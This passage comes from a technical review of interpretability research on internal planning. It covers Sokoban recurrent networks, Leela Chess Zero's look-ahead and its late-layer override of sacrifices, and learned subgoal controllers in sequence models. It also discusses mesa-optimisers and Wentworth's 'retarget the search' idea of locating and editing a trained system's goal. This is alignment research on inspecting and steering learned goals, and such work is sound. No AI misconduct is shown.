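The player-movement channels score low partly because they matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test also included moves that push boxes. For comparison, the best results with the earlier study's probes were 82.5% for box arrows and 20.7% for player arrows. The authors think the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

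These scores show that the plan affects the next move and that the next-action channels control that move almost completely. They don't show that either can fail while the other still works, because every row measures only a change in the next move.

The paper's ablation seems to be better evidence. At each step, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the chosen channels had carried over from earlier steps and recomputed it from only the previous view of the board. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the network's solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Because the groups differ in size, they also tried a random 37 of the path channels, which reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

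These results do not show that one ablation damaged planning while the other damaged execution and left planning intact. The ablation removes only memory, which the next-action channels hardly need because the network works out the next move afresh from the map at every step. Erasing their memory should do little harm even if the channels are indispensable, and the intervention scores suggest that they are. Only eight of the 37 channels are next-action channels, and the rest mark targets and other objects or have no label, so the 10.5% cannot be assigned to one function. The solve rate also cannot distinguish planning from execution, because it falls when either is damaged.

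The ablation is much better evidence on whether the plan lasts from one move to the next. If the network replanned from scratch before each move, removing the stored part would barely lower its solve rate. The solve rate fell by more than half, so on many levels the network must rely on a plan built up over several steps.

Showing the other half of the dissociation would require disabling the next-action channels and checking that the map remains intact. The paper's appendices contain no such test. They describe how the next move gets from the map into the next-action channels, but the only intervention there shows that changing those channels changes the move. The 2024 study replaced the network's final stage, which has about 800,000 parameters, with a 135-parameter probe, and the result could solve boards much larger than those used in training. This may not count as replacing the executor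 while keeping the planner, because the probe read the last network layer, where the next-action channels are, and the network had probably already chosen the move.

Bush and colleagues showed their network boards with no player, where there is no next move to make, and it still planned routes from boxes to targets. In some cases it later lost the routes, for reasons they couldn't explain. The results suggest that planning can start without anything to execute, though the paper shows only a handful of such boards. The test doesn't replace the missing ablation, because it leaves the machinery for choosing a move undamaged.

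The missing test would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could hold the player still, zero the eight next-action channels at every tick, and check whether the path channels still join boxes to targets. The player has to stay still because a wrong move would change the board, and the plan should then change too. The opposite test would be to erase the network's own plan, write a complete set of arrows into the path channels, and see whether the player follows them. The plan might well survive the first test, but the design doesn't guarantee it, because the last layer feeds back into the first at the next tick. The next-action channels could therefore be helping to maintain the plan they use.

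### Could someone give the network a different goal?

In 2022, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a use for discoveries of this kind, which he called "retarget the search". If a trained system contains a search process that finds ways to reach a given goal, people might find where the goal is stored and replace it with a different one. The system would then apply its full ability to the new goal. This requires a separable planner that is also separate from its goal, and a goal that people can find and edit.

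The Sokoban experiments support a small part of this. When Bush and colleagues blocked one route and wrote the first arrow of another, the network filled in the rest, so its planning process can build on an edit. But the researchers chose the route, and the goal of getting the boxes to the targets stayed the same.

The 2024 study came closer to changing a goal. Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes to read which target the network would fill next and which box it would move next, then tried to change those choices. They succeeded in at most 13.2% of cases for the target and 15.1% for the box, compared with 82.5% for a box's direction. The two probes may have picked up by-products of the plan that the network doesn't use. Taufeeque and colleagues also suspect that editing a single square leaves contradictory information on the others, which could make an edit fail even if it changes the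 right representation.

The later account of how the network works makes it less likely that the network stores its goal in one place where it could easily be changed. The chains start from boxes and from wherever a target appears, so the aim of joining the two is built into the weights. One could try writing a false target into the channels that mark targets, an experiment that Taufeeque and colleagues do not report in their 2025 paper. If it worked, it would give some control over which square the network pushes a box to, but the network would still have the goal of pushing boxes to whatever those channels mark as targets.

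The network's preference for short routes is even harder to locate in one place. Taufeeque and colleagues placed two unfinished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The network took the longer route because that chain reached the target with stronger activity. When they started the longer route one square further from completion, the network took the shorter one. In ordinary play, the network takes short routes because chains grow one square at a time and short ones usually connect first. It doesn't appear to store a judgement that shorter is better, so changing this preference would require changing how the chains grow.

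It isn't even settled that the network searches in the sense the proposal needs. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it does not generate several plans, estimate the value of each and pick the best. In 2025, they described it as a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning, and compared the strength of its arrows to a measure of value. The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because fragments of routes compete square by square, and bad ones lose strength, without anything comparing finished plans. By Bush and colleagues' standard this plausibly counts as evaluation, because a route disappears when it leads into a wall. But there is little in this process that someone could change to replace the goal and keep the rest.

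### A grid-shaped network on a grid-shaped game

The DRC's memory has a place for every square of the board, and its kernels connect neighbouring places. This makes a map a very convenient form for its plans, and researchers can find a plan by matching places in the memory to squares on the board. They can't do this with a language model that writes code, because its task has no board.

The findings hold for other networks of the same design. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more from different random starting points and labelled the channels automatically. All four had short-term and long-term path channels, kernels that extend routes, and six to eight next-action channels. On the original network, the automatic method found only seven of the eight next-action channels, and its F1 for box and player channels was 73.7%.

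Bush and colleagues could also read box and player arrows, and use them to change the route, in a DRC with a single layer and nine ticks and in the 24-block network without memory. The result from the 24-block network shows that a plan of this kind doesn't depend on recurrence. However, that network still processes the board as a grid, and nobody has traced its channels as closely as those of the DRC.

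Even in the best-studied network, an important decision remains unexplained. The network sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another, and then returns to the first, which saves walking. Taufeeque and colleagues can't say how it decides when to switch. They have found where the network represents each box's route and the next step, but not where it chooses which box to work on now, which is the decision most like picking a subgoal.

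The evidence was much weaker in another game. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC on Mini PacMan, in which the player eats food in a maze while ghosts give chase. They found little sign of the concept they had used for the player's steps in Sokoban. A version limited to the next 16 steps did better, but they could not tell whether the network represents the direction of each step or only which squares the player will visit. The decoded paths often led to a nearby prize and changed a good deal along the way, as might be expected when the ghosts keep moving. These results are preliminary and come only from probes. Bush and colleagues did not test whether changing the plan would change the player's moves.

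## The chess network: a solution found and then overruled

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess engine. In normal play, a neural network suggests moves and a separate search program explores where they lead. The studies in this section mostly switch off the search and use only the policy network. This network processes a position once and gives every legal move a probability, so any looking ahead has to happen inside that single pass. A bot that plays this way, using a slightly smaller network, has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, which is far better than most amateurs but below the best human players.

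The policy network is a transformer, like most language models, and has 15 layers. Leela keeps a residual stream for each of the 64 squares, whereas a language model keeps one for each token. In each layer, 24 attention heads copy information between squares, and then a feed-forward step processes each square separately. At the end, the network scores a move using only the vectors of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on.

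Unlike the Sokoban network, which keeps its plan from one move to the next, Leela carries over no internal activity between moves. After the opponent replies, it processes the new board from scratch. A plan inside Leela can therefore last only one forward pass, so researchers have asked whether a possible future move affects the choice of the current one.

### The third move affects the first

The first evidence that Leela looks ahead came from Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a record of the best line for both sides. To exclude puzzles that simple rules of thumb would solve, they dropped any in which a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, gave one of the winning side's moves a probability above 10%. They also dropped any in which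 Leela gave one of those moves less than 50%, and kept only puzzles in which the opponent's reply was easy to predict. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

In one of them, White puts a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each side's turn as a move, so the knight move is the first and the rook move is the third.

For activation patching, the researchers made a small change to each board, such as removing a pawn, so that the winning move no longer worked. They chose changes that had a large effect on Leela but hardly any on the weak network. They then copied activity from the changed board into a run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time. In the early layers, the changed square mattered most. In the late layers, the landing square of the first move mattered most, because the output depends directly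 on that square. In between, the landing square of the third move stood out. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Patching the most influential of the remaining squares lowered the log-odds by 0.55 on average.

One attention head, L12H12, often copies information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues cut this connection, one of 4,096 in the head. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log-odds of the right move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a 50% probability to about 18%. Cutting the other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

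They also found heads that follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a knight or a rook. If the third move is a rook move, the rook heads could help the network work out what the rook would do once it arrived. Blocking the information these heads carried away from the third move's landing square reduced the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer lines, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This is the closest the study comes to showing evaluation in Bush and colleagues' sense, because the network seems to use the consequences of a future move and not only its location.

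Finally, a probe given the landing square of the first move predicted the landing square of the third move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights.

### Longer lines and second choices

Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play to its third move. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. Probes could read the seventh move only poorly, though still better than in a random network, so it seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

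L12H12 also carries information back from these later moves. It responds most strongly when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to and the player then moves somewhere else. This holds whether the pattern occurs at the start of the line or two or four moves into it, which suggests that the network reuses one mechanism at different distances. However, the mechanism is specialised by how the line ends, since L12H12 matters more when it ends in checkmate and another head, L12H17, matters more when it doesn't.

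Cruz also selected 609 puzzles with two about equally good first moves, each of which Leela gave a probability of roughly one half. Disturbing the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. Cruz concludes that the network considers several lines. It clearly uses information about both, but this doesn't show that it compares them, because the probabilities have to add up to one, so anything that weakens one line will raise the probability of the other's first move. L12H12 also appeared to handle the two lines independently, without passing information between them.

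### Could it be pattern recognition?

The controls count heavily against the idea that Leela has seen many sacrifices and picks the first move by recognising positions in which one works, without representing what comes afterwards. The changes to the board hardly affected a weaker pattern recogniser, and a single connection from the third move's square mattered more than thousands of others in the same attention head.

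The controls don't rule out a richer pattern that includes the follow-up, such as "give up the knight here and the rook mates there". Cruz says the evidence can't separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. This may not matter much for the question of control levels, because the network would still represent a future move, and that would influence the present one. The distinction matters more for how far the ability extends.

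Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested this through the behaviour of a different network that also plays without search. They trained it without any positions that had, for example, three white queens or two bishops on squares of the same colour. It then completed 54.7% of puzzles containing such positions, compared with 58.8% of ordinary ones, so it can't have been relying on stored positions. On artificial boards with as many as 15 white knights, it still made legal moves 90.2% of the time but found the best move only 2.0% of the time.

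The selection of puzzles is a more serious problem. In 83% of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. In the other puzzles, most of the effects were weaker, and cutting the special connection in L12H12 had less effect than cutting all the head's other connections. The results therefore show that Leela looks ahead in certain sharp positions, but not how often it does so in an ordinary game.

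The selection also kept only puzzles that Leela solves. If look-ahead works just as well in puzzles that Leela gets wrong, something else must determine the move.

### Reading a move out of every network layer

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found thousands of such puzzles with the logit lens, a method the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 for language models. Each network layer adds something to the residual stream, so a researcher can choose a layer, remove the additions of all later layers, and pass the result to the network's normal output stage. For Leela, this gives a full set of move probabilities after each layer. Leela also rescales its residual stream after every addition, and Sandmann and colleagues kept this rescaling when they removed the later layers' additions.

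The 16 resulting players, one for the input and one for each layer, competed in a tournament. Playing strength, measured in Elo (the standard chess rating), rose quickly from 351 at the input to 993 after layer 5 (counting from layer 0). It then rose only slightly, to 1,082 after layer 10. The last four layers raised it to 2,268.

The late layers of the network reorder the moves, rather than just raising the probability of a move that already ranked first. In the middle layers, the ranking of the moves is almost unrelated to the final ranking, and the probabilities are about as spread out as they are at the end.

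These intermediate readings may be misleading. The network never plays the move that the lens shows at layer 6. The lens applies the output stage to unfinished activity, which may be in a form that only the next layers can use. A correct move might also rank first for a bad reason.

### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the correct first move is the top choice after some intermediate layer but not at the output. Using filters much like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solves. They also required Leela to assign more than 50% probability to each later winning move once it reached that position, to ensure that it could finish the line. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice. In 68.3%, Leela plays a quiet move instead.

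One example is a mate in two for Black. Black's queen takes a piece on f1 with check, and although White can recapture, Black mates on the next move. The table shows how the probabilities of four moves change from layer to layer.

| Black's move | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1 (wins) | 46% | 66% | 60% | 88% | 31% | 6% |
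| Queen takes on h2 | 24% | 24% | 23% | 3% | 3% | under 1% |
| Queen retreats to d7 | under 1% | under 1% | 1% | under 1% | 7% | 25% |
| Queen retreats to c8 | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | 2% | 37% |

The winning move already ranks first after layer 0, but the network is very unlikely to have worked out the mate by then. Black's queen can make four captures, which together receive 98% of the probability. The first layer seems to favour captures in general, and one of these happens to win.

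In layer 12, the winning capture rises to 88%, while the capture on h2, which only loses the queen, almost disappears. Two layers later, the network retreats its queen to c8 and loses. When Sandmann and colleagues cut the connection from the third move to the first in L12H12, a head in layer 12, the winning move's final probability fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. So even the small probability left at the output depended largely on look-ahead.

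Look-ahead also works in the forgotten puzzles as a group. The landing square of the third move has the same unusually large influence in the middle and late layers, and probes can decode the move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. A patching test that compares this square with random ones detected look-ahead in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for the test.

It is harder to establish whether look-ahead produced the correct answer, since a capture can rank first for cruder reasons. Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move still ranked first after the second-to-last layer. Cutting the one connection in L12H12 displaced that move from first place in 29.9% of them, while cutting the other 4,095 connections did so in 9.8%. Also cutting the matching connection in L13H3, a head that partly backs up L12H12, raised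 the 29.9% to 44.4%. These two percentages are lower bounds on how often the move's rank depended on look-ahead, because the information may travel by other routes. Still, in more than half of these puzzles, the right move may have ranked first without any help from look-ahead.

The late layers overrule Leela's preference for one move, but that preference does not seem to come with a judgement that the position is won. The network has a second output, the value head, which estimates the chances of a win, draw and loss. In forgotten puzzles, it gives the winning side an average win probability of only 21.6%. The estimate rises to 75.6% once the correct move has been played.

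The correct move is usually overruled very late in the network. In forgotten puzzles, it ranks first after the second-to-last layer in 43.7% of cases and after the last layer's attention step in 63.4%. By definition, it does not rank first at the output in these puzzles, so the final feed-forward step must have displaced it in that 63.4%.

### A preference for safe play

Because the network tends to replace sacrifices with quiet moves, Sandmann and colleagues suspected that it had learned a preference for safety. To measure this, they used an old version of the chess engine Stockfish, which scores positions with handwritten formulas for things like king safety and threats. They calculated how each legal move would change these scores, then weighted the changes by the probability each layer gave the move. Early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opposing king.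 Later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

They then steered the network against this preference. For each score, they used positions from ordinary games to calculate the direction in the network's activity that would most increase the preference for it, then added or subtracted that direction on all 64 squares. The best setting reduced the weight Leela gave to the opponent's threats at layer 13. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, this raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.5%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. It also recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that they hadn't used to choose the setting.

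This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the failures, but weaker evidence that steering uncovers a solution the network has already computed. The same intervention solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, so it must do more than uncover existing solutions. Puzzles reward bold moves, so a network pushed towards such moves will solve more puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether their safety scores merely pick out captures, checks and sacrifices. That explained part of the effect, but the score for the opponent's threats worked considerably better than this explanation would predict.

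Training on these positions would have pushed Leela's policy toward the sacrifice. The policy learns to match the moves that a search visits most, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from training on every forgotten puzzle, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. These positions probably never came up in training, and a preference for quiet moves that works in most games carried over to positions where it fails.

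Overruling earlier solutions does seem to improve Leela's play overall. Without the last layer, its rating drops from 2,268 to 1,670, and it finds the right first move in only 76.7% of the puzzles it normally solves.

### A separate stage, or one more heuristic?

The network could be interpreted as having a planner and an executor, with the earlier layers working out what to do and the last layer choosing the action, sometimes against the plan. The location of the override supports this interpretation, since a single step at the end of the network accounts for most of it, and one can read a good move just before that step. Forgotten puzzles also turned up in four other Leela networks, so they aren't specific to one set of weights.

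However, the late layers also contribute to look-ahead. They include L12H12 and L13H3, and the network first solves many puzzles there, so look-ahead and the shift towards safety overlap in depth. The final feed-forward step is also an odd candidate for an action selector, because it handles each square separately and can't compare moves that land on different squares unless the attention step has already brought the relevant information together. An executor, as defined in the introduction, turns a plan into the next action, whereas a stage that rejects a sacrifice because it looks dangerous is closer to a second evaluation.

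On the alternative interpretation, look-ahead and a preference for safety both influence a move's score, and the final probabilities reflect their combined weight. The last layer would then be where a particularly strong influence happens to be added.

Some support for this comes from a newer Leela network, which *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) broke down into simpler features. In one position, White can mate immediately by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture at 35.8%. Removing White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, raised the mating move to 91.7%. Switching off the first-layer feature that detects this pawn had nearly the same effect (90.6%). Lin and colleagues traced the problem to the network giving too much weight to defensive considerations.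 In this case, those considerations entered at the start of the computation.

They also compared the features behind the network's top two moves in many positions. The 100 most influential features for each move overlapped by only 7% on average, and features affected others in their own set more than those in the other set. Support for each move seems to build up separately as the computation proceeds, and in the later layers it concentrates on the squares where the move begins and ends. The moves seem to compete in parallel, with no obvious point where a planner hands over to an executor. The output stage may encourage this arrangement, though, since it scores each move from its start and end squares.

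Early steering provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the older network towards attacking the opposing king at layer 2, it solved 92.1% of the general puzzles, almost as many as with the best late setting. In the forgotten puzzles recovered by this early steering, about three quarters of the improvement appeared only in the final layer. So the final layer's effect depends on information that can be changed early in the network. A separate selecting stage could also depend on early information, but it would be harder to describe as self-contained.

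On balance, the second reading fits the evidence better. The usual double dissociation would not settle the question, because activity in Leela flows only from earlier layers to later ones. Damage to the last layer can't disturb look-ahead in the layers before it, so the network's design guarantees half of the dissociation.

A better experiment would change how strongly look-ahead supports a move without changing the board. A researcher could turn the signal from L12H12 and L13H3 up or down at the first move's landing square and measure how much the final feed-forward step raises or lowers that move's log-odds. The researcher could then add similar support to the landing square of a different legal move, and repeat the test with moves that lead only because they capture something.

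If the final step selects between candidates, its effect should depend on how strongly the earlier layers support each one, and it should apply the same rule whether a candidate comes from look-ahead, is a simple capture or was implanted. If the final step is one more heuristic, it should reduce the network's preference for a risky move by roughly the same amount regardless of that support. None of these studies ran this test. The result could also fall between the two predictions, because the rescaling after each step means the influences don't add exactly. Comparing moves that start with equal probabilities would reduce this problem.

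## Subgoals inside models trained only to predict the next action

The Sokoban and chess networks were trained to win their games, whereas a language model first learns to predict the next token in text that people wrote for their own purposes. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) recreated this situation on a small scale in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. They trained models to predict the next action in records of agents travelling from place to place, without giving the models the agents' destinations. They then looked for representations of those destinations in the models' activity and tried to change them.

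### Coloured squares, on a grid and for a robot

Both environments contain coloured squares and walls, which move to new random positions in every episode. A task is a list of colours to visit in order. Stepping on the wrong colour ends the episode, and the only reward comes from completing the whole list. In the first environment, an agent moves around a grid one square at a time. In the second, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant walks between the squares, and each action sets the torques on its eight joints.

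| | Grid world | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Board | 7 by 7, with 8 colours and 4 walls | 4 by 4, with 4 colours and 1 wall |
| One action | A step in one of four directions | A torque for each of eight joints |
| Time limit | 100 steps | 500 steps |
| One subgoal | Two particular colours, in order | One colour |
| Training tasks | Three subgoals each | Three subgoals each |
| Test task | Six subgoals | Four subgoals |

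The test tasks are longer than the training tasks and put the subgoals in a new order. If A, B, C and D are the four subgoals in the grid world, the test is A, B, C, D, A, B. The training tasks never go directly from A to B, B to C, C to D or D to A, so every transition in the test is new. The same is true for the ant.

For the grid world, Kobayashi and colleagues produced the records with a shortest-path algorithm. For the ant, they first trained a separate expert by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) and gave it an extra input showing the direction of the shortest path from each square. The records contain only what the agent observed and did, with no rewards, tasks or subgoals.

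The base models trained on these records were a six-layer transformer for the grid world and an eight-layer recurrent network for the ant, each with a residual stream of 256 numbers. Most of the models also learned to predict the next observation, so "trained only to predict the next action" is a slight simplification. In the grid world, some models trained with very little weight on this second task never formed usable subgoals, though Kobayashi and colleagues suspect that this is a quirk of the environment.

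### Reading the destination

Inferring where the agent is going helps a model predict the agent's next step. But the evidence arrives gradually. If the red and green squares are both to the left, a first step to the left fits either destination.

Kobayashi and colleagues trained linear probes to read the current subgoal from each layer of the grid-world transformer. As a walk progressed, the probes put more probability on the right subgoal. Accuracy also rose across layers, from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% around the middle of the network, compared with about 25% for guessing among four subgoals. The probes had to answer at every step, including steps at which nobody could yet know the destination, which lowered their overall accuracy.

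The subgoal stayed readable from the middle of the network to the end, but it became somewhat less readable near the output in models trained for more than 100,000 steps.

The probes show that the model infers another agent's destination, but not that the model would go there if it were choosing the actions itself.

### Setting the destination

To test this, Kobayashi and colleagues changed the model's activity with the rule

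*e* ← *e* + *Ue*

Here *e* is the residual stream at one layer and one time step, and *U* is a learned 256-by-256 matrix. Multiplying *e* by *U* gives a correction, and the next layer receives the sum of *e* and this correction. In the grid world, *U* was restricted so that the correction could vary in only 16 dimensions.

Ordinary steering adds the same direction every time, whereas this correction depends on the model's current activity. In an invented example where *e* has only two numbers, the first records how far left the red square is and the second records how far left the model is heading. A suitable *U* could copy the first number into the second. The activity (2, 0) would become (2, 2), sending the agent left, and (−2, 0) would become (−2, −2), sending it right, two changes that no single fixed direction could produce.

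Each subgoal has its own *U*, which the paper calls a controller. Kobayashi and colleagues froze the base model and used records labelled with the current subgoal to train each controller to make the model predict the expert's actions on the way to its subgoal. They then ran the model on the test tasks, switching on the right controllers in the right order. It completed the new sequences with a high success rate, although the base model had never seen those handovers between subgoals.

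Controllers inserted near the middle of the base model succeeded more often than those inserted closer to either end. This held in both environments and in base models with different numbers of layers. The paper plots the success rates by depth but doesn't give the numbers.

### Readable depth and settable depth

The subgoal can thus be read anywhere from the middle of the network to its end, but it is best set in the middle. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest this is because the later layers turn a subgoal into a move. If the subgoal is "go to red", those layers still have to combine it with the positions of the agent, the red square and the walls to arrive at "step left". A controller near the output would act too late to use those layers, so it would have to work out the step itself, and a single matrix is poorly suited to finding a way around walls.

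It is less clear why early insertion also does worse. The early layers may still be inferring the destination from the agent's past steps, and so may overwrite what the controller set.

The explanation also accounts for why a probe can read the subgoal in layers where changing it has little effect. Information stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it, so a probe near the output might be reading a subgoal that the network has finished using.

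This result is more informative because the controllers are linear, so most of the navigation has to come from the base model. A large non-linear controller might have succeeded near the output by doing the navigation itself, much as the flexible maps of Sutter and colleagues supplied algorithms that their networks lacked.

In language models, what is easy to read and what is easy to set can differ even within one network layer. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, in four models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. They approximate the effect of a small push along a direction *v* as a product:

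effect on the concept ≈ σ(*Jv*) × σ(*r*) × corr(*r*, *Jv*)

*J* describes how the scores of all possible next tokens respond to small changes in the activity, and *r* marks the tokens that express the concept. The first factor measures how much the push changes the output. The second is large when the context allows the concept's probability to change, and the third, alignment, measures whether the push favours the concept's tokens over others. Low values of the first and second factors cut the effect by 84% and 95% respectively, and poor alignment could reverse it.

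The model's output was often not very sensitive to the directions that linear probes found. When Shafran and Geva restricted the probes to directions that affected the output more, steering improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while concept-detection accuracy fell by only 3%. Training a probe only for accuracy does not favor those directions. The same could be true of probes for subgoals, though none of the 50 concepts tested was a goal the model was pursuing.

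The advantage of the middle layers may not carry over to every kind of steering. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained a single steering vector at one layer of a language model that reasons in writing, repeated this for different layers, and found similar performance at many of them. But those vectors were meant to improve the model's reasoning in general, whereas a subgoal controller has to select one destination while the rest of the network works out the steps to reach it. The best depth probably depends on how much the network still has to compute after the intervention.

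### Learning when to switch

So far, the experimenters chose each subgoal and the moment to move on to the next. Kobayashi and colleagues next added a small recurrent network, the metacontroller, to learn both from unlabelled records. It reads the frozen base model's activity at mid-depth and applies a controller there. At each time step:

1. an encoder proposes a new code, a list of eight numbers;
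2. a switch produces a value β between 0 and 1;
3. the metacontroller mixes the proposal with the previous code, so that new code = β × proposal + (1 − β) × previous code;
4. a decoder turns the result into a matrix *U*, which changes the base model's activity as before.

If β is 0, the old code stays in force. If β is 1, the proposal replaces it.

During training, the encoder receives the whole record, including later events, because a destination often becomes clear only towards the end of a walk. It could therefore pass along the next action at every step. To discourage this, the training objective rewards accurate action prediction and penalizes the information the encoder passes on, with a penalty that grows as the encoder's proposals depart from random noise.

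This penalty is why the metacontroller keeps using the same code. A proposed code that the switch doesn't use can be pure noise, which incurs no penalty. The smallest penalty that still allows good predictions of the actions comes from sending one informative code at the start of a subgoal and keeping it until the agent reaches that subgoal. The objective doesn't specify how often to switch or reward β for being close to 0 or 1. Yet in the paper's example records, β stays near 0 most of the time and jumps towards 1 when the subgoal changes. The switch uses only past and present information, so it can also work when the future is unknown.

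Kobayashi and colleagues then checked whether the codes have the same effect in new situations. They collected codes that had led the ant to a particular colour and inserted them into other episodes. When they inserted a code for blue at step 30, the ant reached blue in 36% of cases, compared with 23% without the code. They also inserted the code for colour 1 just after the ant had reached colour 0, a sequence that did not occur in the training tasks. This raised the success rate from 10% to 24%.

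The effects were modest, and the ant still missed its target most of the time. The codes came from other layouts and from random samples, so some may have been poor examples. Still, the tests show that a code can redirect the ant partway through a walk, including turning it back, which rarely happened in the training records.

### Freezing the base model

The metacontroller found the subgoals only when the base model stayed frozen. For comparison, Kobayashi and colleagues trained the two together, starting from random weights in the grid world and from the already trained base model for the ant. They repeated the training with different penalties on the information carried by the codes, and plotted the amount of information against how well the combined system predicted actions.

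When the base model was frozen, the metacontroller's switches lined up with the subgoals over a range of information penalties. In that range, a little more information greatly improved prediction. When the base model was trained along with the metacontroller, this pattern disappeared, and at most penalties the metacontroller switched only once, at the very beginning. The base model could presumably learn to produce a whole episode's actions from that single code, so training did not encourage a separate code for each subgoal.

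Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that the first stage of training gives the base model an internal organisation that matches the subgoals. This seems right, because freezing the base model should not have mattered so much if the metacontroller alone had imposed the division into subgoals. However, the analysis is fairly narrow. It uses one randomly chosen base model per environment, and the researchers judged by eye which switching patterns matched the subgoals.

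### Rewarding subgoals instead of single actions

The next step was to use the codes to learn the test tasks from reward alone. Ordinary fine-tuning, with a close relative of GRPO, failed. GRPO is a standard way of training language models that compares the reward for each attempt with the average. Each attempt by the trained base model had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of completing the task, so there was almost never a success to learn from.

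Kobayashi and colleagues replace the encoder with a new policy network, a method they call internal reinforcement learning. The network takes the base model's activity as input, without access to the future, and outputs a code. The base model acts under that code until the switch triggers a new one. For the policy, the base model is part of the environment, and a whole walk to a coloured square is one action.

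Choosing codes instead of single actions shrinks the search. If every code led reliably to one of the four grid-world subgoals, six randomly chosen codes would complete the test once in 4,096 attempts on average. Training on codes also makes it easier to learn from a success. Ordinary training spreads credit for one final reward over every step of the episode, and the random variation at each step adds noise. Kobayashi and colleagues derive, for a simplified case, that this noise grows with the number of steps when training works on single actions, but not when it works on codes.

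Internal reinforcement learning reached a high success rate in both environments, while all the alternatives failed to learn within a million episodes. Success for the ant was measured relative to the expert, which completed the test task in only 70% of attempts. One alternative used a metacontroller that had to choose a new code at every step. It began with a fairly high success rate but didn't improve, which suggests that keeping a code for more than one step matters for learning from success as well as for achieving it by chance. Success rates stayed close to zero for the metacontroller trained together with its base model and for CompILE, an earlier method that also looks for subgoals in unlabelled records but doesn't use a trained model's activity.

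Much of the margin over ordinary fine-tuning comes from the choice of task. The researchers built the tasks out of subgoals and gave no reward for partial success, conditions under which a method that finds subgoals should have the greatest advantage. They advise caution for this reason and leave larger models to future work.

The closest results from language models address only parts of this idea. *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR* (2026) steered a language model's internal activity during reinforcement learning so that it would try more varied answers. With the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this gave an average score of 30.3% on mathematics problems, compared with 25.5% for ordinary GRPO. Steering the GRPO-trained model afterwards raised its score only to 25.8%, so most of the gain came from what the model tried during training. This supports exploring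 through internal activity, but the comparison does not test whether the model has subgoals. *HiPER* (2026) trains language-model agents to state subgoals in words and then act on them, and assigns credit separately across the resulting segments. Because the designers supply this hierarchy, its usefulness is not evidence that models form one on their own.

### How much of the hierarchy was already there

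The complete system has a planner and an executor as the introduction defines them. The policy network decides what to do by choosing codes, and the base model turns each code into movements. But the researchers added the policy network, the switch and the controllers. Like the designers who gave their robot fast and slow units, they also built in a part suited to holding something steady. The relevant question for end-to-end trained agents is how much of this structure the base model had before these additions.

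The base model very probably had the lower control level, because a linear controller can't walk an ant around a wall. The ability to reach a given colour must therefore be mostly in the base model's weights. Controllers also generally worked better when the grid-world base model had trained for longer, which partly answers the worry that they would find subgoals in any network, even one with random weights.

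The evidence for an upper level is weaker. The base model must have some way of switching subgoals, because it can reproduce the sequences in its training records. That could be a habit, such as heading for C or D after finishing A. When it acts alone, it repeats familiar sequences and doesn't explore new combinations of subgoals. The probes read only the current subgoal, so they can't show whether the model represents the next one. Kobayashi and colleagues also didn't test whether the model compares possible subgoals by their consequences, as Bush and colleagues' definition of planning requires.

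Even the role of the current subgoal is partly unknown. The base model can follow a subgoal set by a controller, but the controller might work through a pathway that the model rarely uses. A direct test would be to remove the readable subgoal from an uncontrolled model at mid-depth and check whether its predictions get worse mainly where the destination matters, such as at a fork between two colours. Because the researchers applied the controller at every step, they also didn't learn whether the base model would keep going to red if the controller acted only once, or whether it normally carries a subgoal forward instead of inferring it again from its past steps.

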